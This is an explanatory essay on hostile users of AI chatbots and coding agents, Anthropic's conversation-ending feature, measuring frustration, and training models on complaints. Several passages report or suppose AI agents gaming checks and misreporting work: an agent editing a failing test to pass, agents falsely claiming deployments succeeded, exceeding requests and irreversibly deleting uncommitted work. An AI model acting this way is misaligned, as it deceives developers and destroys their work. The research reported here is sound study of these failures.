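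Platformer's *The scientific case for being nice to your chatbot* reports that Anthropic's researchers found fairly reliable representations of feelings such as happiness and distress inside a model, and that these affected its behaviour, sometimes for the worse. Such representations don't establish that the model feels anything, but pressure might still push an agent towards shortcuts. For example, a coding agent that has failed three times in front of an angry developer could make a failing test pass by editing the test, which would look like success and end the complaints. Whether or not something like desperation plays a part, developers can guard against this by checking what the agent changed, especially after repeated failures.

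It is sensible for users to describe the fault. An agent should extract whatever description a rude message contains and work on it exactly as it would if the message were polite.

### Telling hostility from frustration

A simple way to separate a user's request from the hostility around it is to delete the insults and see what is left. "Undo that, you idiot. I'll do it myself" still contains an instruction, so the agent should undo the change. "Morning, you worthless tin can, what is the capital of Mongolia?" is still a question, and the best reply is "Ulaanbaatar". The agent needs to consider the hostility itself only when little or nothing is left.

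Even when a user is hostile, an agent should first check whether it made a mistake. CNews reports that 52% of the rude messages in Searchable's data were triggered by the chatbot not following an instruction, giving false information or misunderstanding the request. Swearing is also too common to show that a user is abusive. In a survey by Tidio, which sells customer-service software, nearly 70% of users admitted to swearing at a chatbot, and people often thanked it afterwards, according to TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*.

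If an insult has no visible cause, the agent can ask once what went wrong. When a journalist at TechRadar told Claude that she hated it, Claude replied that if it had got something wrong, it would rather hear the specifics. A reply like this invites a frustrated user to describe the problem and gives a hostile user little to argue with.

An agent doesn't have to be submissive. In the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 (the model's standing instructions), Anthropic tells Claude that it need not apologise to someone who is needlessly insulting and "can insist on kindness and dignity" (quoted in Willison, 2025). An agent can still apologise for a mistake, such as exporting dates wrongly, without accepting the user's insults.

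Transferring a hostile user can also harm the employee who takes over. But rudeness to a machine is a poor predictor of how someone will treat a person. In Quantum Metric's survey, 42% of British consumers admitted to being ruder to chatbots than to human staff. A company might therefore still transfer a stuck customer who has sworn at the AI agent, but warn the employee about any threats and let them end the conversation.

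### Ending abusive conversations

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic bans sustained abuse of Claude AI models* describes this as a last resort for persistently harmful or abusive conversations, after attempts to redirect the user have failed. A user who keeps asking for harmful content after several refusals can also trigger it. The user can't continue that conversation but can start a new one or edit an earlier message, according to *Anthropic’s Claude can now end ‘persistently harmful or abusive’ conversations* (2025). Briefly's *Claude AI will end 'persistently harmful or abusive user interactions'* notes that Claude doesn't end the conversation when users show signs that they may harm themselves or others. This exception is important for any agent with a similar ability, because a person in crisis may also be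 abusive.

Anthropic described Claude's ability to end persistently harmful or abusive conversations as a precaution for the model's sake. Roth reports in *Claude AI will end ‘persistently harmful or abusive user interactions’* that the company had observed "apparent distress" in Claude during such conversations. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*, Anthropic said it was "highly uncertain" about the moral status of language models and called the feature a way to reduce the risk, with little downside, in case their welfare matters.

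Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has also prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". When it announced the change, the company said the rule is meant for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel with no discernible purpose. According to the announcement, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the rule does not apply to ordinary frustration and pushback, dark themes in creative work, or the testing or study of models.

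These exemptions appear in the announcement but not in the policy itself, where the ban is a single line. The general part of the policy allows Anthropic to warn users it suspects of a violation, or to limit, suspend or terminate their access. The announcement, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*, describes a milder practice in which ending conversations on Claude.ai and in Claude Code "will remain the primary enforcement mechanism". A frustrated developer who swears at Claude Code therefore has good reason to expect no penalty, but that expectation depends on Anthropic's stated intentions.

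The argument for such rules is that if a model might be harmed by pointless cruelty, and stopping it has almost no downside, then stopping it is reasonable even if the chance of harm is small. Some supporters care more about the people involved. According to CNews, Chris Donnelly, the head of Searchable, told The Register that discouraging abuse of AI should help people get more from chatbots and improve how they treat one another. His company's data covers only conversations with chatbots, so it can't show whether people treat one another better.

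Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, objects to the whole approach. In an essay quoted by CBS News, he argues that Anthropic is in effect training Claude to think it may be conscious, and that people may be unable to control an AI that believes it has rights. His argument applies most strongly to training a model to make claims about itself. A company could use a separate program to end abusive conversations without teaching the model anything about its own status. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* makes a simpler complaint, that Anthropic enforces politeness towards Claude while admitting it doesn't know whether Claude is a person. But people often take precautions against uncertain harms, so the uncertainty alone doesn't count against the rule, which should be judged by how much it burdens users.

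One drawback is that the terms are vague. Anthropic has not publicly defined "abusive" in detail, and "no discernible purpose" depends on what an observer can discern. A researcher who tests how a model reacts to insults may look exactly like someone who enjoys insulting it. CNews mentions an experimental GitHub project, a "torture chamber for AI", whose creators tried to apply ideas from a research paper on how language models represent pain. Observers could disagree about whether that is research or needless cruelty.

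False positives can outnumber correct decisions to end a conversation because real cruelty is rare. Suppose that a million conversations include 100 with sustained cruelty and 30,000 in which a frustrated user swears. A system that ended 90 of the 100 and mistakenly ended one in 200 of the 30,000 would cut off 150 frustrated users. More than 60% of its decisions to end a conversation would be wrong, and they would all affect people whom the agent had probably already failed to help. In Searchable's data, men used 22 swear words and insults per 10,000 words and women used 16.5, so a system that relied on such words would put men at greater risk of being wrongly cut off.

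The threshold for a handoff applies here as well, with B as the benefit of ending a truly abusive conversation and C as the harm of ending another. If the benefit is entirely to the model, B has to be multiplied by the probability that the model can be harmed at all. With B at 14 and C at 6, the threshold is 0.30 for someone who is certain that it can. For someone who puts the probability at 10%, B shrinks to 1.4:

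6 / (1.4 + 6) = 0.81

Someone who is sure that models can't be harmed might still end a conversation to save computing costs or discourage hostility, but not for the model's sake.

The harm from cutting a user off by mistake varies widely. A person chatting about films can open a new conversation. A developer four hours into a session may have to explain the whole project again, and a customer whose account is suspended loses access to everything. Suspending an account should therefore require much stronger evidence than ending a conversation, and a person should review the suspension. Before ending a conversation, an agent should check whether the user is in danger, whether it has left a mistake uncorrected, and whether it has given a clear warning, since a frustrated user can respond to the warning by going back to the problem.

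## Tracking frustration across many conversations

A company can compare the share of flagged messages before and after each release to see whether its product is improving. It doesn't need to act on any single flag. Alex Kim inferred from the leaked code that Claude Code's word list serves this purpose, and Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has confirmed it. In a reply quoted in Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language*, Cherny wrote that his team plots the flagged messages on a dashboard as one of several signs of whether people are having a good experience.

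A word list that misses most frustrated messages can still reveal a trend. Suppose a list never flags a message by mistake and catches 10% of frustrated messages. If frustration rises from 5% to 6% of messages, the flagged share rises from 0.50% to 0.60%, so both increase by a fifth. This works only while the list catches the same proportion of frustrated messages. If a new release attracts politer users and the list now catches only 8%, the flagged share falls to 0.48% even though frustration has risen to 6%.

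A chart also doesn't show why the rate changed, so someone has to read the conversations or ask the users. Tangermann reports that Rahat Chowdhury, a developer who examined the leaked code, found a fuller mood classification that applies only to Anthropic's employees. When an employee seems frustrated, the program prompts them to share the transcript, which can show the developers what caused the frustration.

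### What developers push back against

In public logs of coding sessions, complaints and failures are only loosely related. SWE-chat, a dataset that Baumann and colleagues maintain, had grown to almost 18,000 sessions by September 2026. In its Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back against it on 50.2% of prompts. Yet a language model rated 87.5% of sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success. The researchers scored 100 sessions themselves and gave 88 of them 50 or more, so the model's ratings were not unusually high.

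However, a score of 50 is a low threshold, because the model's instructions assign 50 to 69 to sessions that leave a significant part of the task incomplete or the solution with a known defect. The instructions also treat repeated corrections as a reason for a lower score, so the score partly measures pushback itself. Even so, the two figures show that counting pushback is a poor way to count failed sessions.

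Interruptions are ambiguous too. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step was to finish its plan and start carrying it out, a step that makes up only 0.1% of all the agents' tool calls. Many of the developers who interrupted at this point were probably reviewing the plan. Counting every interruption as a failure would therefore penalise an agent for showing its plan first.

Baumann and colleagues also grouped prompts by topic. Pushback reached 74% for both user interface work and debugging of version-control records. But 61% of the debugging prompts came from a single repository, owned by the company whose tool collects the logs. A high rate for one topic can therefore reflect one team's project.

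Tang and colleagues sorted 16,118 breakdowns by form to find out what goes wrong. One breakdown can take several forms, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | Asked for confirmation after the developer had told it not to | 38.33% |
| Misread the request | Built infinite scrolling instead of separate pages | 26.95% |
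| Misreported its own work | Claimed that a deployment had succeeded when it had not | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | Broke the build | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | Blamed the cache for a fault in one file | 11.56% |
| Went beyond the request | Edited code when the developer had asked for an explanation | 10.20% |
| Ran a malformed command | Used the wrong path | 2.87% |

The most common cause was a failure to follow a clear instruction (36.49%). Vague or inconsistent instructions from the developer accounted for 15.36%, and in 26.85% of cases the cause was unclear from the log. This breakdown is more useful to a product team than a frustration rate because each cause suggests a different fix. An agent that breaks explicit instructions needs a better way to track them, while one that misreads vague requests may need to ask more questions.

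In 90.50% of these breakdowns, the developer lost only time and trust. In 11 cases, or 0.07%, the agent did damage that was hard to reverse, for example by rewriting a project's history and deleting uncommitted work. These cases would be too few to notice in an overall rate, so a company should count them separately.

Breakdowns also cluster in particular projects. After a session with a breakdown, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. One wrong setting can therefore cause complaints for weeks, so counting affected projects as well as messages helps distinguish a widespread defect from a persistent local one.

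### Whether negative tone points to a failure

Users express dissatisfaction much more often around at least one kind of failure. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim about its work and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. In one case, the agent had passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the changes to the wrong repository. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of 849 messages from these cases, compared with 17.90% of 849 random messages from other SWE-chat sessions.

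Part of this gap arises because every selected case had to include a user's objection. Without the first objections, the share was 30.71%, still well above the comparison figure. Yang and colleagues did not match the two sets by the state of the task, so users may have been reacting to broken software rather than to the false report. Their counts imply that 139 of the 188 first objections, or 74%, expressed dissatisfaction. A company that counted only dissatisfied messages would have missed about a quarter of the moments when users caught a false claim.

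In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2026), Chen, Malhotra and colleagues collected star ratings from users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They read 20 sessions with low ratings and saw users become more frustrated after spending several turns on concrete problems such as failed tests and missing dependencies. This supports treating an angry message as a sign of a defect. Because all 20 sessions had low ratings, they can't show how often users stay calm when they face the same problems.

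Tone is still weak evidence about any one user. It was among the most useful features for predicting ratings, along with whether the agent had pushed code to the shared repository. But the best model's predictions correlated only 0.29 with users' ratings. LLM judges that read the full session did worse, at 0.14 to 0.23.

The four studies differ in who supplied the labels and whose sessions are missing.

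| Study | Who or what supplied the labels | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Language models, tested against 100 human labels (79% accuracy in telling pushback from other messages) | Sessions whose output the developer abandoned entirely, and private company code |
| Tang and colleagues | GPT-5.4, with samples checked by experts | Breakdowns that developers fixed or rejected without comment |
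| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna, with labels reviewed by the researchers | False reports that nobody noticed or that the agent never admitted |
| Chen and colleagues | Users, through star ratings | The roughly 95% of interactions without a rating |

The missing cases can distort the ranking of problems as well as the totals. Developers have to message an agent to stop it from breaking their instructions, but they can fix a small coding error themselves. Tang and colleagues therefore expect their data to cover broken instructions more completely than small coding errors.

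### Users who leave without complaining

Users may not complain about most failures. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used language models to label 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and 63% were labeled as containing a failure. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these failures, 12% were visible, and 9% were mixed. A company that relied on complaints would have noticed at most about a fifth of the failures.

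These shares are rough. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so never responded to the answer. Among the longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%. Two of the labelling models agreed closely (a kappa of 0.84), but both worked from the same summary of signals. When they read the conversations directly, kappa fell to 0.62. Agreement between models also doesn't show that the user would have called the result a failure.

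Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests and found fewer failures, most of them still invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so this test can't measure how often people complain about current models.

Experience with AI strongly affects who complains. According to *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least fluent users, compared with 22.1% among highly fluent users, who were more inclined to push back and refine the result. If a product fails 1,000 times a week, 900 times with the least fluent users and 100 times with highly fluent ones, about 208 of the failures will be at least partly visible. If users gain experience and the split becomes 700 and 300, the number of visible failures rises to about 335, a 61% increase, although the product fails no more often.

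A worse release can also produce fewer complaints. When Chen and colleagues compared two models in OpenHands, GPT-5's user ratings were 7.83% lower than Claude Sonnet 4's, and its sessions contained 32% fewer user messages. The researchers think people often gave up earlier. A count of angry messages might have fallen simply because users were writing less.

Users who leave without saying anything can affect success scores just as much. The tool behind SWE-chat publishes a session's log only if the developer commits some of the work, so it misses sessions in which the developer discarded everything. The average success score in the recorded sessions is 73.2. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if 20% of all sessions were abandoned and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 58.6.

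A company can look for silent failures in what users do after the conversation. A clinic can check whether patients who closed the chat without an appointment then phoned the receptionist. The maker of a coding agent can check whether developers kept the code and came back the following week. Neither measure is conclusive, since a patient may have changed their mind and a developer may have finished the project. A short survey of a random sample of silent users would help interpret these measures.

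Voluntary ratings are a poor substitute for that survey. Only about 5% of OpenHands interactions received a rating, and users who gave one tended to write more messages. Chen and colleagues found little difference between rated and unrated sessions on their other measures, so users who don't leave ratings may well have similar problems. But only 12.75% of users rated more than one session, which makes it hard to compare the same person's opinion before and after a release.

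### Correcting the measured rate

Even among users who do write, the flagged share is not the share who are frustrated. It includes false alarms and omits the cases that the detector misses:

measured rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose a company uses a detector with the error rates that GPT-4o had on the booking data, and the flagged share rises from 20% to 22% after a release. The true rate of frustration before the release is (0.20 + 0.83 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.83 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.79, or 3.8%. The same formula gives the true rate after the release only if the detector's error rates have not changed.

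| | Flagged | Recall | Specificity | Truly frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 20% | 0.96 | 0.83 | 3.8% |
| After, same error rates | 22% | 0.96 | 0.83 | 6.3% |
| After, slightly more false alarms | 22% | 0.96 | 0.81 | 3.9% |

The same rise of 2 percentage points can mean that frustration has gone up by two thirds or barely moved. A small change in specificity matters this much because most flags are false alarms. Specificity could easily change if the new release offered patients more time slots, which would lead to more polite refusals, or if the company updated the model that acts as judge.

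A company would need about 5,800 labelled conversations with non-frustrated users from each release to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in specificity from 0.83 to 0.81. A detector with fewer false alarms would reduce the problem. In the example, false alarms rise by about an eighth, from 17% to 19% of non-frustrated users, which adds 2.4 percentage points to the company's estimate of the true rate if it doesn't notice the change. With two examples in its prompt, GPT-4o wrongly flagged only 3% of non-frustrated users. The same proportional rise would add about half a point, so GPT-4o with this prompt is better for following a trend, even though it misses a third of the frustrated users.

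The rate of frustration is harder to measure than the change in that rate. GPT-4o's specificity of 0.83 comes from 372 conversations, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.79 to 0.87. If 20% of conversations are flagged, a specificity of 0.87 implies a true frustration rate of 8.4%. A specificity of 0.79 implies −1.3%, which is impossible, so at least one of the inputs would have to be wrong. But across that range of specificity, the rise from 20% to 22% flagged corresponds to an increase of 2.4 to 2.7 percentage points in the true rate, as long as specificity and recall are the same before and after.

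The safest approach is to label a random sample of flagged conversations and another of unflagged ones after every release. The company can then calculate:

true rate = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × share of unflagged users who are frustrated

If 18% of the flagged users and 0.2% of the unflagged users turn out to be frustrated, the true rate is 0.20 × 18% + 0.80 × 0.2%, or about 3.8%. This calculation doesn't assume that the detector behaves as it did before the release. With 500 labelled conversations from the flagged group, the first term is accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points. The second term needs a larger sample because frustrated users are rare in the unflagged group.

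Chen and colleagues used a related method to compare versions of OpenHands. It combines the ratings that users gave with a model's predictions for all sessions:

estimated average = mean rating + λ × (mean prediction for unrated sessions − mean prediction for rated sessions)

The weight λ is larger when the predictions are more informative. If the model consistently predicts one star too few, the error cancels because it appears in both means. Chen and colleagues report that the method narrowed their uncertainty ranges by nearly 40% on average, enough to establish that users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

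That improvement looks too large for predictions with a correlation of 0.29. In theory, the predictions can at best multiply the width of the range by √(1 − r²), where r is their correlation with the ratings. A correlation of 0.29 would narrow the range by about 4%, and a 40% reduction would require a correlation of 0.8. The model may have predicted better in the comparisons than in the general test. But if it was trained on some of the same ratings, the published ranges are too narrow. The method also assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population, which is doubtful when people choose whether to rate.

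### Comparing releases when the users change

A perfect detector can still produce a misleading trend if the company's users or their tasks change. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 breakdowns per user message when developers used an agent in a code editor and 0.051 when they used one from the command line. If the command line's share of messages grew from 10% to 60%, the overall rate would fall by a third, from 0.124 to 0.083, without any improvement in either setting.

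Command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months, which may partly explain their finding that breakdowns became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026. Their fitted trend falls by about 0.12 breakdowns per message over that period. A complete switch from editors to the command line would account for only 0.081 of this, so the switch alone probably doesn't explain the fall. Better models or changes in which developers published their logs may explain the rest.

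Tang and colleagues also found that broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of the breakdowns. Because the overall rate of breakdowns was falling, this doesn't establish that either problem became more frequent. A dashboard should plot each problem's rate per message next to its share of all problems.

Comparisons of frustration are more reliable when they cover the same kind of task in the same setting, and more reliable still when conversations are assigned at random. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned each new conversation to one version of the agent, so that on average both versions received similar users and tasks. Running the same detector on both sets of conversations over the same weeks also prevents an update to the detector from creating a difference. The detector could still raise more false alarms for one version because of its style of reply, so a sample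 from each version still needs labels.

### Privacy and the law

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Scientific American that how a company uses a frustration signal is a separate question from how simple the detector is. She is concerned that a company may later use the data in ways its users did not foresee and never agreed to. For example, a company could use frustration scores to decide which customers get a discount, or give an employer the scores of staff who use its coding agent.

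A dashboard needs only the number of flagged messages and the total number of messages for each release. If the company stores those two numbers without linking them to accounts, nobody can later use them to judge individuals. Finding the cause of a failure requires reading conversations, but a small sample is enough, and the company can ask the users in that sample for permission, much as Anthropic reportedly asks its employees through Claude Code.

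Users should also know that the detector exists. Many people learned of Claude Code's word list from a leak. In a useful notice, the company would explain that the product checks messages for signs of frustration, what it stores and for how long, and whether the result affects replies or accounts. Some users may swear less once they know, which would lower the detector's recall and make later months on the chart harder to compare with earlier ones. The company can mark the date of the notice on the chart and label a new sample.

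In the European Union, the legal rules for a frustration detector depend largely on whether it analyses words or the voice. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data comes from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. A detector that uses only the content of typed messages uses no biometric data, so it falls outside the definition. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices interpret the definition this way for written text, but they treat the way a person types, such as keystroke rhythm, as biometric. A detector that only matches messages against a word list probably isn't an AI system under the Act, because the Act's recitals exclude software that only follows rules written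 by people.

A detector that infers anger from pitch, timing and loudness will usually count as emotion recognition under the EU's AI Act. The Act lists emotion recognition among the high-risk uses and requires companies that use such a system to inform the people exposed to it. It also bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Commission's guidelines, a call centre may track its customers' anger by voice but not its employees'. A programmer who talks to a coding agent at work is the vendor's customer but also another company's employee, so charting frustration in programmers' voices could fall under the ban. Analysing only a transcript would probably avoid this, but it would miss the tone of voice. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's courts ultimately decide what the Act means.

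The EU's General Data Protection Regulation still applies to text detectors that fall outside these rules. Messages linked to an account are personal data, so the company must tell users why it processes them and may not reuse them for an incompatible purpose. A company that told users it measures frustration to find defects can't simply pass the scores to the people who set prices or decide which accounts to close.

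## Improving a model from users' complaints

Developers can use complaints to train a model as well as to find product defects. They usually take the reply a user complained about, obtain a better reply to the same request, and train the model to favour the better one.

### From a complaint to a training pair

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, built 20,281 such pairs from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Their process has three steps:

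1. Detect the complaint. GPT-4 labels user messages as satisfied or dissatisfied, using a rubric adapted from SPUR.
2. Build the pair. GPT-4 summarises what the user wanted, such as short and direct answers, and writes a new reply with that summary as an instruction. The new reply becomes the preferred response, and the one that caused the complaint becomes the rejected response.
3. Train on the preference. The model gets the conversation up to the point where the rejected reply appeared, and training makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely.

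In the clinic example, the rejected response is the offer of 4:15, which led the patient to write "After 6." The preferred response might be "Thursday has no openings after 6." The training example leaves out the patient's "After 6.", so the model learns to respect the time limit before the patient has to repeat it.

False alarms in the first step carry over into training. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators less on dissatisfaction (kappa of 0.50) than on satisfaction (0.69).

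A common method for the third step is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p₊ / r₊) − log(p₋ / r₋)])

p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities the model gives the preferred and rejected replies, and r₊ and r₋ are the probabilities from a frozen copy of the model made before training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred reply 20 times more likely and the rejected one 20 times less likely, the bracket is 6.0 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.44.

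### The content of a complaint and its tone

The content of a complaint is what the user says was wrong, and its tone is how upset the user sounds. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user writes "I said YES or NO only". This calm message shows that the model should keep the first word and delete the rest. "USELESS!!!" would have shown more anger, but the fault could equally have been the answer itself, its length or the lack of an explanation.

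Their training method uses the content directly, without building pairs. The model computes the probability of each word of its original reply twice, once normally and once after reading the user's next message:

score of a word = log(probability with the next message / probability without it)

Suppose the complaint lowers the probability of "water" from 0.60 to 0.03 and raises that of "YES" from 0.80 to 0.88. Their scores are −3.0 and +0.1, so training discourages the extra words and has little effect on the answer. If the user had changed the subject and asked for 27 × 4, the probabilities would barely change and the model would learn almost nothing from the message, so the method needs no separate detector for complaints.

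In a 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much a complaint's content helps a model repair a reply. They had a language model plant errors in good answers to difficult questions and write complaints at three levels of detail. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised the answers.

| What the complaint contained | Fixed by the large model | Fixed by the small model |
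|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The two middle rows come from a smaller sample, and the figures in the paper's other tables differ slightly but rank in the same order. Vague complaints can also reduce the number of errors a model fixes. When the planted error swapped a cause and its effect, the large model fixed 84.8% of the answers without a complaint and 79.6% when told only that they were wrong. The complaints varied in detail but not in anger, so the experiment doesn't show what effect tone would have.

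Specific criticism also seems to help in training. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a model on step-by-step criticism of its reasoning, and it scored 16.11 points higher than with a right-or-wrong reward. The two versions also used different training methods, so the criticism may not account for the whole difference. With the same type of training, the model scored 5.27 points higher when it was shown criticism than when it was shown the correct solution. Another model wrote the criticism, and few users would write anything so thorough.

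Tone is still useful for deciding which complaints to read first, but it can skew the scores that a reward model gives replies during training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chat models in production, found that reward models built on user reactions gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns and too little to the quality of the last reply.

### How DRIFT trains on dissatisfaction

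*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from dissatisfaction because users express it more often than satisfaction. Of the 88,920 WildFeedback conversations they counted, 12% contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. In their own count of 148,715 conversations, Shi and colleagues found 9% and 4%. The percentages therefore depend on which conversations are included, but the ratio is similar.

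The method begins with a short warm start on 491 pairs in which a user complained about one reply and was satisfied with its revision. It then repeats a cycle:

1. Take a reply that dissatisfied a user and keep it as the rejected response.
2. Show the current model the whole conversation, including the complaint, and ask it for an improved reply. This becomes the preferred response.
3. Train the model on these pairs with DPO, then use the updated model to write new preferred responses for the next cycle.

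DPO learns from the difference between two replies, so a model trained only on its own output has little left to learn once the two become nearly identical. DRIFT prevents this by keeping the rejected replies fixed. It doesn't check that each new reply is better than the one it replaces, but relies on this being true often enough.

Wang and colleagues tested DRIFT on versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters. WildBench scores answers to difficult requests from real users. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often an LLM judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The last column gives the best result on each measure across two training-set sizes and two cycles.

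| Model and test | Before training | After the warm start | Best DRIFT result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, WildBench | 48.66 | 49.11 | 51.69 |
| 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 37.69% | 42.67% | 46.64% |
| 7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 39.73% | 42.06% | 42.72% |
| 14B, WildBench | 55.08 | 54.93 | 58.37 |
| 14B, AlpacaEval 2 | 36.65% | 40.25% | 48.76% |
| 14B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 43.58% | 45.78% | 47.46% |

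The gains on WildBench are about 3 points for both models. The paper's headline figure of 6.23% for the smaller model is the same gain relative to its starting score. On AlpacaEval 2, the gains of 9 and 12 points fall to 3 and 4 after correction for length, and the 491 warm-start pairs account for more than half of the corrected gains. The paper's highest figures for the larger model, 7.61% and 12.29 points, come from a different dataset, which uses GPT-4's scores of the replies instead of users' complaints.

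The content of the complaints contributed little to these results. When Wang and colleagues removed the complaint and the request for an improvement from step 2, the 7B model still reached 51.04 on WildBench and a best win rate of 46.77% on AlpacaEval 2. DRIFT therefore seems to use a complaint mainly as a sign of which reply to reject.

Even that sign may matter less than it appears, because the rejected replies came from older versions of ChatGPT, which may have been worse than Qwen2.5 whether or not anyone complained. Two results support this. Training the 7B model towards ChatGPT replies that users had liked, as a competing method did, lowered its WildBench score from 48.66 to 37.86. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a different small model to imitate the ChatGPT replies in WildFeedback, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Moving a model away from any old ChatGPT replies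 might therefore improve it. Rejecting randomly chosen ChatGPT replies would test this, but Wang and colleagues' published comparisons don't include that test.

### The dispute over noise

Liu and colleagues compared complaints with random conversations. They used GPT-4o-mini to find complaints, although it misses many of them in full conversations. They then had the same model write new replies in two ways, either from the original request alone or from the request, the old reply and the complaint.

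A reward model first compared the two versions on conversations from the LMSYS collection. The version written with the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, and 19% when it was given just the original request.

They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 new replies of each kind. MT-Bench has 80 short, hand-written questions, while WildBench's requests are longer and more complex. The table shows the results for training data from WildChat.

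| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Old replies, marked only as liked or disliked | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies where users had complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New replies written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

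Much of the improvement came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, and random requests were enough for that. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint produced the best training data for MT-Bench but much worse data for WildBench. Results with the LMSYS data were similar, except that the complaint didn't help Mistral on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues conclude that complaints are informative about users but noisy as a training signal.

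One explanation they suggest is that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes. If the developer asks for a CSV export and later writes "Actually, make it Excel instead", a reply that takes the later message into account will produce an Excel file. Training the model to give that reply to the first request teaches it to produce Excel files for people who ask for CSV. WildBench's requests are mostly clear and detailed, so a model that guesses at unstated wishes will do worse on them.

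Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued in September 2026 that the usual evaluation fails to show the benefit of using complaints. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had models revise the replies with and without seeing the complaint. A language model then checked whether each revision resolved the complaint and, separately, chose the better of the two.

| | Large model | Small model |
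|---|---|---|
| Complaint resolved, without seeing it | 70% | 26% |
| Complaint resolved, after seeing it | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision written without the complaint | 55.4% | 51.8% |
| Judge preferred the revision written with the complaint | 32.5% | 35.0% |

The judge's preference could be reasonable if both revisions solved the problem and one was better written. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked at cases in which only the revision written with the complaint solved the problem. The judge chose that revision in 34% of 215 cases from the large model and 54% of 274 cases from the small one. The researchers found that judges tend to reward style, and that a model is worse at judging errors it couldn't fix itself. Shi and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-4 often failed to choose the reply that matched a user's wishes until it received those wishes as a checklist.

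This reply has several weaknesses. The results cover only the 47.9% of complaints labelled as applying to everyone. Human agreement with the resolution measure was also low on real conversations, with a kappa of 0.24 on 63 examples. The true benefit could be larger than reported if the measure makes random errors equally often on both kinds of revision, or smaller if it is more likely to rate revisions that echo the complaint as resolving it.

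The measure also favours revisions written with the complaint, because it scores whether a revision did what the user demanded, and the model was shown the demand in only one of the two conditions. A reply can satisfy a mistaken demand and become less accurate. The planted errors avoid this problem because the correct fix is known. Complaints helped there too, but a language model wrote those complaints, not real users.

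Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised replies but didn't train a model. Their explanation that the judges were biased fits Liu and colleagues' 19% result well, because that reward model had no information about what the user wanted. It fits the WildBench results less well, because the trained models were answering new requests and there was no later complaint for the judge to overlook. Complaints can be very useful for fixing a reply to the user who complained, yet still be poor data for training a model that serves other people.

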